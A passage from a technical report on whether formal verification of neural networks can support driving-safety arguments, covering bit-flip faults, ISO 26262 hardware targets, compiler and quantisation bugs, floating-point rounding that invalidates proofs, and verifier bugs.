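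Amir and colleagues do not list shared errors as a limitation, but they concede that the method cannot guarantee that the selected networks are correct or generalise well. Their support for the hypothesis is empirical. Among the networks that the algorithm removed, pairs of good ones disagreed less than pairs of poor ones on all five benchmarks, by 21% to 63%. They could also argue that the algorithm does not need errors to be independent, because it compares networks over the whole domain. Two poor networks that make the same mistake on one input will still have a high threshold if they differ strongly on another. This defence fails when the data cause the whole pool to err in the same way, as they could in the missed bend.

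### What a driving network would add

None of the five benchmarks is a driving network. Mountain Car has only two inputs, the car's position and speed. The closest work on driving compares or combines several networks but does not use a verifier to search a whole domain. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) lets networks vote on traffic signs, and *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes reliability measures for groups of object detectors.

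Some limitations that Amir and colleagues list would be serious in a car. The method assumes a single right answer, but a car can often pass an obstacle safely on either side, and two good networks that choose different sides would get high disagreement scores. Engineers must also know the range of inputs in advance, which Amir and colleagues consider difficult when the inputs come from another network, as the boxes around vehicles do in the cruise-control example. For camera pictures, the blends of clear and foggy scenes in the steering study by Ghalan and colleagues could serve as Ψ. But the networks in that study have at least a hundred times as many neurons as those in Cartpole, and each query would involve two of them.

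The selection algorithm also only ranks the networks it receives, so it would still have kept at least one from a pool like the sixteen additional main-road networks in that study, all of which failed.

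## Whether hardware faults can be assumed away

Cheng and colleagues assume in their safety argument that no hardware fault appears, and therefore that the car's computer runs exactly the network the verifier analysed. This is a reasonable starting point for random faults, because engineers can estimate how often a chip will fail and have standard ways to catch a failure before it affects the brakes or steering.

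### Standard protections

Error-correcting memory stores check bits alongside the data, commonly 8 for every 64 data bits. Each check bit records whether the number of ones in a group of bits is odd or even. The groups overlap so that each bit, if it alone flips, causes a different combination of checks to fail, and the memory can find the bit and flip it back. Two flips in the same block cause a combination of failures that matches no single bit, so the memory can report the error but not repair it. Three or more flips may go unnoticed.

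A faulty processor can compute a wrong result from correct data. In a lockstep processor, two cores run the same program and a circuit compares their outputs. The cores often run a few clock cycles apart so that one disturbance does not affect both at the same step. A difference between the outputs shows that one core is wrong but not which one, so the computer restarts or hands over to a backup. A third core allows a majority vote. Self-tests check for permanent defects by feeding known inputs to a circuit and comparing the results with stored ones. They run when the car starts, and often during driving too.

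### Targets for the highest integrity level

Part 5 of ISO 26262 sets the hardware requirements (ISO, 2018). The standard's second edition is still current, and ISO (2026) gives 14 October 2026 as the start of a 12-week ballot on a draft of the next. Engineers measure failure rates in FIT, where 1 FIT is one failure per billion hours. The standard's hardware targets are strictest for ASIL D, the highest integrity level.

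| Metric | What it measures | ASIL D target |
|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | Share of the failure rate that cannot cause a hazard on its own, for instance because a safety mechanism catches it | At least 99% |
| Latent-fault metric | Share of the remaining failure rate that does not stay hidden until a second fault makes it dangerous | At least 90% |
| Probabilistic metric for random hardware failures | Average rate of dangerous failures | Below 10 FIT, or 10⁻⁸ per hour |

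The chip maker Renesas gives the example of a broken clock monitor, which does no harm until the clock itself fails. Another chip maker, Infineon, notes that the current edition also allows an alternative to the third metric.

Chip makers publish the figures that engineers need for these calculations. For a chip that connects a control unit to the car's data network, Texas Instruments (2021) estimates 19.08 FIT of safety-related failures and a single-point fault metric of 80.75%. The dangerous remainder is

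19.08 × (1 − 0.8075) = 3.67 FIT

On its own, this chip misses the 99% target and would use up more than a third of the 10 FIT allowed, so an ASIL D function would need further protection around it. Nobody can make a comparable calculation for a network's design faults.

A rate of 10 FIT is one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. At 100 km/h that is 10 billion km, about 15 times the distance between fatal accidents on German motorways. A network that errs on one frame in a million makes an error every 28 hours. Hardware that meets its target should therefore add little to the risk from design faults.

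The computers that run large networks make that target harder to reach. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), which predates the standard's current edition, warned that automated driving needs hardware orders of magnitude more powerful than traditional car electronics, and that many of the standard's detailed analyses become burdensome or even impossible. Full duplication also roughly doubles the hardware. Bensalem and colleagues list protection against transient and permanent faults among the unsolved engineering problems of learned components.

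### One flipped bit in a weight of 0.5

Networks often store each weight as a 32-bit number made up of a sign bit s, an 8-bit exponent E and a 23-bit mantissa m:

value = (−1)ˢ × (1 + m/2²³) × 2^(E − 127)

For a weight of 0.5, s and m are 0 and E is 126, or 01111110 in binary. The effect of a flip depends on which bit it hits.

| Flipped bit | New weight |
|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.50000006 |
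| Highest mantissa bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

Flipping the lowest mantissa bit changes the weight by about 6 × 10⁻⁸, which is on the scale of ordinary rounding differences between processors. Flipping the highest exponent bit adds 128 to the exponent E and so multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸. None of the other 31 bits can make this weight larger than 1 when flipped alone.

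Most bit flips don't change a network's answer because each neuron adds up many terms, and a small change in one hardly affects the sum. If the neuron is off, its output stays at zero unless the change is large enough to switch it on. A classifier also reports only the class with the highest score, so the scores can shift a little without changing the answer. But a flip that turns a weight into 10³⁸ makes that weight dominate every sum it enters, and later layers pass the huge value on.

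Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested how bit flips affect three image classifiers by flipping one random bit per picture. Flips in weights changed 1.8% to 2.4% of the correct classifications, and flips in neuron values changed 1.3% to 1.6%. No flip in a mantissa bit changed a correct classification. Flips in the highest exponent bit caused more than 99% of the errors from weights. Since a random flip hits that bit one time in 32, roughly 58% to 77% of the weight flips that hit it must have changed a correct classification.

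A proof about the intended weights does not cover any of these altered networks. The toy network from earlier computes h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and y = h₁ + h₂, and a verifier can prove that y never exceeds 1.5. If a flipped sign bit changes the first formula to ReLU(x₁ + x₂), both neurons return 1 for x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, so y is 2. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 32 million variants with a single flipped bit. Even at two seconds per proof, which α,β-CROWN often needed for the small ACAS Xu networks, checking them all would take two years.

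### Bit flips in driving systems

In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) flipped pairs of bits in the weights of openpilot's network while it drove a simulated car through four traffic situations, such as a vehicle cutting in. When the flips were placed at random, the car got too close to the vehicle ahead in 0.5% of runs, which never happened without flips. It left its lane in 1% of runs with or without the flips, and there were no accidents.

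The random flips affected only sign bits, never the exponent bit that caused nearly all the weight errors in the classifiers, so this result is less reassuring than it looks. When the team searched for the most harmful bits, it found mostly exponent and sign bits, and hazards became frequent. A random fault is unlikely to hit exactly those bits, since there are more than 53 billion possible double flips. The risk from an ordinary random flip probably lies between these two results, but neither experiment measured it.

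The classifier results may also be too optimistic for driving. Zhao and colleagues point out that openpilot's last layers compute continuous quantities such as distance and speed, so they cannot absorb an error the way a choice between classes can. The number format also affects the size of the error. A newer version of openpilot uses 16-bit weights with a 5-bit exponent, so the worst flip turns 0.5 into 32,768 instead of 1.7 × 10³⁸, but 32,768 is still far outside the normal range of a weight.

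Zhao and colleagues chose double flips because standard error-correcting memory cannot correct them. The memory can usually detect them, however, and a car could then reload the weights from permanent storage. Without this detection, a flipped weight affects every frame until the next reload, whereas a flipped neuron value affects only one frame.

In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) report tests in which real Jetson boards, small computers from Nvidia, drove a car in the CARLA simulator. They injected one, three or five bit flips into the perception network, the planner or the controller. Faults in perception did the least damage and faults in the controller the most, because the controller's commands go straight to the steering and brakes. This partly supports the usual division of work. The controller in these tests is a short conventional program, which engineers can run on lockstep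 cores at little cost, while the perception network needs a much larger processor.

### Chips that are defective from the start

A permanent defect remains after a restart and can corrupt the same calculation repeatedly. If the program carries on without any sign of an error, engineers call this silent data corruption. Operators of large data centres have found many cases. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) describes an investigation, begun by Facebook in 2018, that identified hundreds of affected processors.

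*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 5,000 chips per million in Google's data centres are defective despite passing the manufacturer's tests, at least ten times as many as the industry expects. About 1,000 per million corrupt data silently. The median faulty processor produced one wrong output in roughly 1,200 hours of checking, and the median faulty machine-learning accelerator one in roughly 1,100 hours.

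These are not automotive chips, whose rate may be lower. But suppose that one car chip in a thousand develops such a defect over 10,000 hours of driving. That is a rate of 0.001/10,000 = 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 100 FIT, which is ten times the ASIL D limit for a single chip. If lockstep or some other mechanism catches 99% of these defects, 1 FIT remains. The field data therefore do not rule out meeting the target, but meeting it depends heavily on the share of defects that the protection catches.

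Self-tests may miss hardware faults. For one type of server, tests before deployment found only 12% of the defective machines. Manufacturers could not reproduce the fault in 36% of the chips that Google returned, although Google had picked interesting cases rather than a random sample. One possible reason, given in *ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026), is that a defective chip can run the same instruction on the same inputs correctly at one moment and incorrectly the next, depending on what else the chip is doing and on its electrical state.

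They ran tests based on this idea on more than 3,000 servers that were suspected or known to be defective, and detected 100 of them. Checking each instruction by repeating it caught 39% more servers than the tests' original checks of final results. Only one of the defective servers they analysed made errors in tests of a single instruction. The others made errors only in longer sequences, sometimes whole programs. A short self-test at start-up could easily miss such defects. Lockstep is less vulnerable, because two cores are unlikely to have the same manufacturing defect, but Mitra and colleagues stress that duplication takes extra chip area and energy.

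### Lost frames and failing cameras

A faulty sensor or cable can deprive the network of good images even when the computer running it is intact. Yuan and Kurdahi report how often a car with separate perception, planning and control completed its task when some camera frames did not arrive in time.

| Manoeuvre | 1% of frames lost | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 99.6% | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.2% |
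| Sharp bend | 100% | 99.6% | 96.3% | 88.8% |
| Overtaking | 97.1% | 87.5% | 73.8% | 54.6% |

In every failed run, the weights were unchanged and the frames that arrived were undamaged, so a proof about how the network handles single frames would have remained valid. In the earlier braking example, the car travels 3 m between frames at ten frames per second, so losing two frames in a row adds 6 m to the error in its distance estimate, more than the 5 m it can tolerate. If 10% of frames go missing at random, two in a row are lost about every ten seconds. Timestamps make lost frames easy to detect, but the car still has to act safely until the next frame arrives.

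Gradual degradation is harder to classify. A camera with dead pixels is malfunctioning and falls under ISO 26262, whose hardware part expressly excludes nominal performance, while a healthy camera dazzled by low sun falls under ISO 21448. Both can produce the same white patch, and the network cannot distinguish the two. An engineer can partly account for such faults in the proof by including the damage in the input condition. For example, a verifier can let one pixel of a known picture take any value, as in some of the VGGNet-16 queries in the 2026 competition. A successful proof then covers that dead pixel in that picture, but covering a slowly clouding lens would require a numerical description of the clouding.

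### Range checks as hardware protection

Geissler and colleagues tested range monitors like those described earlier, with limits for whole layers. This protection needs fewer resources than duplication. It caught at least 98.9% of the weight flips that changed a classification, and at least 99.4% of such flips in neuron values. It raised no alarms on the test pictures when there were no faults.

The check works well for hardware faults because harmful bit flips usually produce enormous values, though some of its alarms are unnecessary. In one of the three networks, 18% of the alarms for neuron flips were for flips that had not changed the answer. The same kind of check did much worse at testing whether a scene is familiar, catching only a fifth of the errors in the runway example.

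The check can also repair the damage by setting every out-of-range value to zero. With ten flips per picture, all in sign or exponent bits of the weights, the unprotected networks lost at least half of their correct classifications. The repair reduced this loss to about 1% or less. In a test with traffic-camera pictures, flips in neuron values most often made the network misclassify an object as empty background, which is the most dangerous mistake when the object is a pedestrian. The repair prevented more than 91% of the most common dangerous confusions.

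The team tested only random transient flips in classifiers, not permanent defects or networks that compute steering. The check also misses errors that stay within the limits, as in the toy network. With the flipped sign bit and inputs of 0 and 1, h₁ and h₂ both equal 1, which is within their normal range of 0 to 1. There is no alarm, although y breaks the proven limit. In the intact network, h₁ + h₂ never exceeds 1, so a monitor that also checks this sum detects the fault.

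If the monitor checks the whole region that a proof covers, the proof's guarantee holds even after a bit flips in the early layers. The late layers and the monitor still have to run correctly, but they are small enough to duplicate. This protection is weaker for requirements that apply only on bends, because a flip could also cause an error in the characterizer that recognises the bend.

### Arguing the two kinds of fault separately

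Suppose that a proof holds whenever the hardware works and that the software is correct. A forbidden output then requires a hardware fault that no safety mechanism has caught, so it cannot occur more often than such faults do. For hardware that meets the ASIL D target, this is less than once in 100 million hours. The bound holds even if hardware faults and unusual scenes are not independent. Engineers can therefore replace the assumption that faults never happen with a fault rate that they can support with evidence, though only for the property that the verifier has proved.

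The two problems are no longer separate if the hardware team relies on the network's tolerance of faults. For example, the team might count only 2% of bit flips as dangerous because the rest did not change any classifications in fault-injection tests. That percentage applies only to the network and images tested, and retraining can change it. Retraining can also change the limits used in range checks, because they come from the training data. Geissler and colleagues acknowledge that these limits affect the safety argument. A more varied training set usually widens them, which can let more bit errors go undetected, so engineers would have to repeat the fault injection after each retraining.

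An unfamiliar scene can also set off the hardware check when the hardware is fine. If the check then sets a value to zero, it changes the network's answer to an image the network might have handled correctly. The verifier should therefore analyse the network with this repair included. This is easy if the repair cuts a value x back to its upper limit T, because the result is x − ReLU(x − T). Setting the value to zero gave better protection overall, but it makes the result jump from T to 0 at the limit, and a verifier's straight-line bounds fit a jump badly.

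Engineers can often determine afterwards what caused an alarm. Running the same picture again removes a transient error in a neuron value, and comparing the weights in memory with the original file reveals a flipped weight. If the alarm returns on a second, healthy processor with intact weights, the cause is probably the scene.

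## Whether software faults can be assumed away

Unlike a random hardware fault, a software fault recurs whenever the same conditions do. Engineers therefore can't replace the assumption that the software is correct with a failure rate, and have to show that the assumption holds.

### The case for the assumption

The inference code, which runs a trained network, multiplies, adds and compares numbers according to known formulas. Unlike the weights, it is ordinary software with a specification, so a reviewer can check a matrix multiplication against its definition.

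Part 6 of ISO 26262 covers software development from safety requirements to tests of the finished embedded software. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) counts 75 development techniques in Part 6, 34 of them for single units of code, and finds that many still apply to machine-learning components. According to Verifysoft's *ISO 26262 Road Vehicles*, the standard highly recommends that tests at the highest integrity level take every branch of the code and satisfy modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) explains that developers who don't test on the car's own computer have to analyse how the test environment differs from it. Part 8 adds requirements for confidence in software tools, such as compilers.

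These coverage measures suit the inference code but provide little information about the weights. A ReLU routine has a single decision, whether the incoming sum is positive, and two test values cover it whatever the weights are. Treating every neuron as a separate branch doesn't help either. In their 2017 paper on the motorway predictor, Cheng and colleagues point out that a network with a smooth activation function, such as the arctangent, contains no branches, so one test satisfies MC/DC. With ReLU, the measure is subject to the exponential growth described earlier. The measure is therefore either trivial or unattainable depending on the activation function, whatever design faults the network has.

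*Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) concludes that some requirements in Part 6 of ISO 26262 cannot apply to a neural network, and UL expects the standard's third edition to tailor that part to machine learning. Cheng and colleagues proposed replacing test coverage with formal analysis. But a proof from such an analysis is useful only if the car runs the same function that the verifier analysed.

### From the training file to the car

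Verifiers usually read a network from a file in ONNX, a common exchange format. Before the same network runs in a car, engineers may convert it again, store its numbers in fewer bits, compile it for a particular chip and connect it to the chip maker's library, and each of these steps can change the function the network computes.

Export is the least worrying step, at least when the number format stays the same. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) converted four image classifiers and a text classifier with four widely used toolchains. All 34 converted models that kept strict 32-bit arithmetic gave the same answer as the original on every test input (7,854 pictures or 1,938 sentences). Rane also found five defects in the converters, but each stopped the process with an error, though two did so only when the finished model was loaded. Nvidia's TensorRT caused a less obvious problem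 because by default it may use a shorter number format unless the engineer forbids it, and this changed nine of one network's answers.

Quantisation changes far more. It replaces each number with a small integer, typically from −128 to 127, multiplied by a scale. With a scale of 0.01, a weight of 0.1234 becomes 12, which represents 0.12. Engineers often choose the scales by running a few hundred calibration pictures through the network. When Rane quantised the classifier ResNet 50 with ONNX Runtime, accuracy fell by only 0.15 percentage points, but 4.07% of the answers changed. The new version corrected 102 errors and made 114 new ones, which nearly cancel in the accuracy figure. The other changes replaced one wrong answer with another. A second set of calibration pictures produced a version that disagreed with the first on 3.44% of the pictures. A proof about the original network does not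 cover either quantised version.

In most of the changed answers, the original network had barely preferred one class to another. Rane therefore suggests comparing the two versions on the 200 pictures where that preference was narrowest. This test flagged all 40 image-classifier conversions that changed at least 0.5% of the answers, and none of the exact ones.

A compiler then merges neighbouring operations (operator fusion) and generates code for the chip. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, examined 296 high-priority bug reports for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. In 57 of them (19%), a compiled model returned wrong outputs without any error message. They also studied 116 confirmed bugs of this kind. In one, a model that should have returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 on six successive runs returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5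 and 5, because the compiler reused an outdated version of the calculation. A test that ran the model only once would have missed this. Five existing testing tools together detected only about a third of the bugs in Li and colleagues' benchmark. The researchers' own method found 23 new bugs, all of which PyTorch's developers confirmed or fixed.

Other compilers have similar bugs. *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* (2026) reports 25 in PyTorch, TVM and ONNX Runtime: 10 silently produced wrong results and 15 caused crashes. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) reports 42 confirmed bugs, 6 of them silent. These counts don't give the probability of a fault in a particular car, because many of the bugs need unusual settings or extreme values, and a manufacturer that keeps to one network and one compiler version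 uses only a small part of the compiler. Still, the counts make it hard to assume without further evidence that the compiler is correct.

Even the correct result can be debatable, as one of the silent bugs shows. The program added up the outputs of softmax, a function that turns scores into shares of 1, and rounded the sum down to a whole number. The compiler replaced the sum with exactly 1, which is right in ordinary mathematics. On a computer, however, the sum can come out slightly below 1, in which case the original program returns 0 and the compiled one returns 1. A verifier that uses exact arithmetic would accept the compiled program's result.

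The chip maker's library determines how a long sum is divided among parallel units. It may also use an instruction that multiplies and adds in one step, rounding once instead of twice. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, compared five ways of computing the same network layer in PyTorch and found that their results usually differed slightly, even though none contained a bug.

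### Why correct programs can disagree

A 32-bit floating-point number has about seven significant decimal digits. Near 10⁸, neighbouring numbers are 8 apart, so −10⁸ + 1 rounds back to −10⁸. The order of addition therefore matters:

(10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1

10⁸ + (−10⁸ + 1) = 0

Suppose a verifier has to prove that this sum is at least 0.5. If it adds in the first order, no step needs rounding, and its proof is correct for exact arithmetic. But if the car's software adds in the second order, it gets 0, which violates the property.

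Most verifiers are sound with respect to exact arithmetic. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call this theoretical soundness and prove that it does not imply soundness for the deployed network. Interval bounds do hold for the deployed network if the verifier uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding as the car. If the order is unknown or varies between runs, as it can on parallel processors, the bounds fail for some inputs. Checking every possible order is impractical for long sums, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is intractable in general.

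They also tested eight verifiers on networks designed to mislead them, and misled all eight. Every verifier gave proofs for a network that classified only 0.11% of test pictures correctly when run at a different numerical precision. Because these networks were built to deceive the verifiers, the result doesn't show how often an honestly trained network would violate a proof.

Jia and Rinard's earlier study is closer to that case, because most of it used ordinarily trained networks. They adjusted the brightness of pictures until an exact verifier could only just prove that small changes would not alter the classification. They then looked for a change within the proven range that did alter it when the network ran in PyTorch, and found one in 82 of 320 cases. CROWN, which over-approximates, did not give a proof for any of the adjusted digit pictures. An over-approximating method can therefore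 leave some room for rounding errors, but it is not designed to do so.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested how far such accidental room can be trusted. He used a formally verified certifier, a program that proves a classification stays the same within a given distance of a picture. For three ordinarily trained networks he found false certificates, but only for distances of about two millionths or less. At the usual distances, he searched the certified test pictures and found none. When he altered the weights of one network to magnify rounding errors, its accuracy hardly changed, but at least 24 of 9,549 certificates became false. For a manufacturer that trains its own network, rounding is therefore a small risk compared with quantisation or a compiler bug. The risk could be larger with a network from an untrusted supplier, who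 could alter the weights in this way.

### Borderline counterexamples in the 2026 competition

Rounding also makes it harder to judge verifiers. In earlier editions of the verification competition, a counterexample counted even if it met the stated conditions only to within a small tolerance. This effectively changed the question, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both would be right.

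In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required every counterexample to meet the input condition exactly, and they checked its output by running it through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime. Suppose an output of 1.5 or more is forbidden. If the run gives 1.51, the counterexample is valid and refutes any proof of the property. If it gives 1.49995, the output falls short by less than the permitted 0.0001. The tool that produced the counterexample still gets full points, but the organisers do not penalise other tools that reported a proof.

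Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their reference run also rounds its results. The rule makes borderline decisions reproducible, but a car using a different library could still produce the forbidden output.

### Bugs in the verifiers

Verifiers can also produce false proofs because of bugs unrelated to rounding. The competition described earlier includes a set of queries with hidden counterexamples, for which any claimed proof must be wrong. *SoundnessBench* (2024), which introduced this set, exposed bugs in three well-established verifiers, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou. The first two share a library for computing bounds, and its developers then fixed a bug that the benchmark revealed.

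Proving the verifier itself correct would be best, but *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes this as nearly infeasible for a mature tool, because such tools are complex libraries that run on several platforms. The alternative is the written-out proof mentioned earlier, which a small, separate program can check.

For ReLU networks, much of this check is simple addition. In the toy network with inputs between 0 and 1, the case where x₁ is at least x₂ gives y = x₁ − x₂. To show that y cannot exceed 1.5 in this case, the verifier lists three inequalities:

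x₁ ≤ 1

−x₂ ≤ 0

−x₁ + x₂ < −1.5

The first two come from the input condition, and the third is the condition that y exceeds 1.5. Added together, they give 0 < −0.5, which is impossible. By Farkas' lemma, if linear inequalities have no common solution, some weighted sum of them produces a contradiction like this. Once the verifier has found the weights, the checker only has to multiply and add. The checker repeats this for each case and confirms that the cases cover all inputs.

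Marabou can write such proofs. Its built-in checker also uses floating-point numbers, so researchers built another in Imandra, a language that lets them prove properties of the checker itself (*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, 2025). The main drawback is the size of the proofs. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) states that a proof can grow exponentially with the number of neurons because it has to record every case split.

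Another approach is to prove the verifier's method correct once instead of checking each result. *TorchLean* (2026) does this for interval propagation in the proof assistant Lean, but work on the full branch-and-bound search of α,β-CROWN is still in progress. Murray proved his theory in a similar system, Rocq, but the program that applies it is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. Even a fully checked proof about exact arithmetic doesn't cover the rounding done by a car's computer.

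### Proving the quantised network

Integer addition gives the same result in any order, as long as no sum exceeds the largest number the chip can store. For example, 10⁸ − 10⁸ + 1 is 1 whichever terms are added first. Jia and Rinard therefore suggest restricting weights and neuron values to multiples of fixed steps, so that the verifier and the car can compute exactly the same values. The proof then also covers the network that runs in the car, including any changes made by quantisation.

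Ordinary 8-bit conversion often still uses floating-point arithmetic to rescale values. Rane cites an experiment by Shin in which one 8-bit network ran on seven classes of hardware. The network's decisions were identical only on hardware that used the same integer routine.

Engineers also have to do the proof after calibration and repeat it whenever they change the scales. Networks whose weights can take very few values can lose accuracy or robustness. The competition's traffic-sign classifiers, whose weights take only two values, were easy to mislead with small changes.

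### A margin larger than the rounding error

Engineers can keep the usual arithmetic if they prove slightly more than they need. Jia and Rinard warn against choosing the extra margin by feel, since nothing guarantees that it exceeds the rounding error. Murray instead calculates how large that error can be. Let m be the lead of the winning class over another class, L a limit on how fast this lead can change with the input, and ε the permitted distance from the picture. The classification is safe in exact arithmetic if m > L·ε for every other class. With rounding, the condition becomes

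m > L·ε + E

where E bounds the combined rounding error at the picture and anywhere within distance ε of it. If m is 0.5 and L·ε is 0.4, the certificate survives a rounding error of 0.03 but not one of 0.12.

The table gives the share of test inputs that Murray could certify for networks running in 32-bit arithmetic. For the last column, he also ran each network at higher precision and used the measured values to tighten E.

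| Task | Ignoring rounding | With a bound on rounding | With a tightened bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Pictures of clothing | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Small colour photographs | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| Particle collisions | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Characters, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| Characters, 47 classes | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

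Most tasks lose few certificates, but the colour photographs lose more than half of theirs. The network for 62 classes of characters has the same architecture, yet it loses only about one percentage point. Murray attributes the photographs' loss to their many input values, which make the inputs large compared with the permitted change. Camera networks in cars have far more input values, so they may lose even more certificates.

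The method certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic. Its error bound grows with the number of terms in a sum multiplied by the relative rounding error of each operation. Each photograph has 3,072 inputs, so this product is 3,072 × 2⁻¹¹ = 1.5, and the bound allows errors as large as the values themselves. The newer openpilot network stores its weights in 16 bits, but it may calculate at a different precision.

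The margin is easier to accommodate when a requirement can be tightened slightly. If a motion predictor must never suggest more than 3 m/s sideways, proving a limit of 2.9 m/s would be nearly as useful and would leave a wide margin for rounding. But engineers still need to calculate a bound on the rounding error, and Murray's method so far covers only fully connected classifiers. The margin also doesn't protect against a compiler bug, which can change an output by any amount.

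### Fixing the execution environment

If the car always performs the same operations in the same order, a verifier can follow them exactly. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, distinguish four levels at which engineers can specify a network:

| Level | What the specification fixes |
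|---|---|
| 0 | The mathematical formulas |
| 1 | Also the number format and what happens on overflow |
| 2 | Also the order of every addition and multiplication |
| 3 | Also the processor units, registers and rounding, so that results match bit for bit |

Ordinary proofs are at level 0, but Szász and colleagues' condition for sound interval bounds requires details from the higher levels. Reaching those levels is difficult, as Valot and colleagues describe reproducing a training framework's exact behaviour as a lot of work that is valid for only one version of the framework. A manufacturer would also have to either give up library updates and some of the fastest parallel routines or analyse the network again after each change.

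Better tools could reduce this work. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) discusses a safety profile of ONNX with rigorous definitions, but notes that its usefulness depends on qualified import, export and code-generation tools. Engineers can also apply software verifiers directly to the inference code, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that earlier attempts at this had mixed results. It also shows that SoftSign, an activation function that never decreases in exact arithmetic, sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic. A cruise control proved in exact arithmetic never to accelerate more when the gap shrinks could therefore break that rule slightly in the car.

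Valot and colleagues prefer to give the deployed version an error budget. In the earlier braking example, the car can tolerate distance estimates up to 5 m too long. If the trained network's estimates are never more than 4.8 m off in tests, the deployed version's estimates may differ from them by up to 0.2 m. Engineers can measure the difference by running both versions on the same pictures, which also catches compiler and conversion bugs that change the estimates for those pictures. The pictures don't need labels, because the trained network's estimates serve as the reference.

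This check is statistical, however. Rane's perfect agreement on 7,854 pictures shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.04% of similar pictures would get a different answer. Lowering that limit to one in a million would again take millions of independent pictures. Without a proof of every step between the file and the chip, even a proof that covers every input to the trained network gives only statistical assurance about the network running in the car.

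## Whether proofs have reduced design faults in practice

A proof about the trained network could help engineers find and remove design faults, even without a proof of every step between the network and the car. This would make roads safer only if verification finds faults, engineers build better networks as a result, and cars with those networks have fewer accidents. There is good evidence that verification finds faults in research networks, and some evidence that searching for faults leads to better networks. None of the studies described so far compares the accident rates of cars with and without verified networks. Such a comparison would require the very long test distances calculated earlier.

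### Searching for faults in a real car

The faults that verifiers found in the earlier sections, such as the 36 counterexamples for traffic-sign classifiers and the steering error that peaked at 60% of full low sun, were all in research networks. *Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia, 2021) describes a search for faults in the software of an actual automated car. The search used a requirement written in a formal logic and a scene described in Scenic, a language in which a short program covers a range of scenes. In this case, a pedestrian started to cross after 7 to 15 seconds, walked 4 to 7 metres and hesitated for 1 to 3 seconds.

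A second tool, VerifAI, chose values from these ranges, ran each scene in a simulator and measured how close the car came to breaking the requirement. It can use these measurements to choose later tests. In over 1,000 simulated tests, it found several dozen violations. The team repeated some of these tests on a track with the real car and a robotic dummy, and saw several unsafe runs and one collision. The car's path on the track differed significantly from its simulated path, but its behaviour was broadly the same.

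This is good evidence that formal methods can find faults in a real car, but VerifAI only searches for counterexamples, and finding none does not prove that none exist. The benefit came from specifying the requirement and the range of scenes precisely. Fremont and colleagues add that existing verification methods do not scale to systems with complex learned perception. Four years later, Kaulen and colleagues still called neural network verification an open problem.

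### What users of nn-dependability-kit reported

In the abstract of the toolbox paper, Cheng and colleagues write that engineers used a proprietary version of the kit to "improve the quality" of the Audi highway component, but in the main text they write only that it served to "understand the quality". They do not name a fault that the kit found, give before-and-after figures, or say which of its tools the engineers used. Any improvement could therefore have come from the data checks or the monitor instead of the verifier. Audi also helped to fund the work, so this is not an independent assessment. The later study of an Audi network reports proof attempts, but only the one about the larger steering error succeeded.

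*Application of the Neural Network Dependability Kit in Real-World Environments* (Sahu, Vállez and colleagues, 2020) gives much more detail about two projects outside driving. The Irish company Ubotica was developing a network to detect signs of diabetic eye disease in retinal images. The Turkish company ISSD was developing one to detect pedestrians and stationary vehicles in images from road-tunnel cameras. Staff from fortiss helped both companies choose tools from the kit.

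| Tool | Retinal images | Road tunnels |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of scenarios by the data | Not used, too few labels | Not used, conditions hardly vary |
| Formal reasoning | Not used | Not used |
| Statistics on active neurons | Used | Used |
| Coverage of neuron combinations | Used | Used |
| Loss of confidence under noise | Used | Used |
| Runtime monitor | Used | Not used, human operators check the alarms |

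Both teams skipped formal reasoning because they did not understand their networks' learned features well enough to write a risk property. So assumption A3 of the kit's safety argument, that engineers can specify their domain knowledge formally, did not hold in either project. Sahu and colleagues also describe how developers could use a verifier's counterexamples to train a better model, but neither project reached that step.

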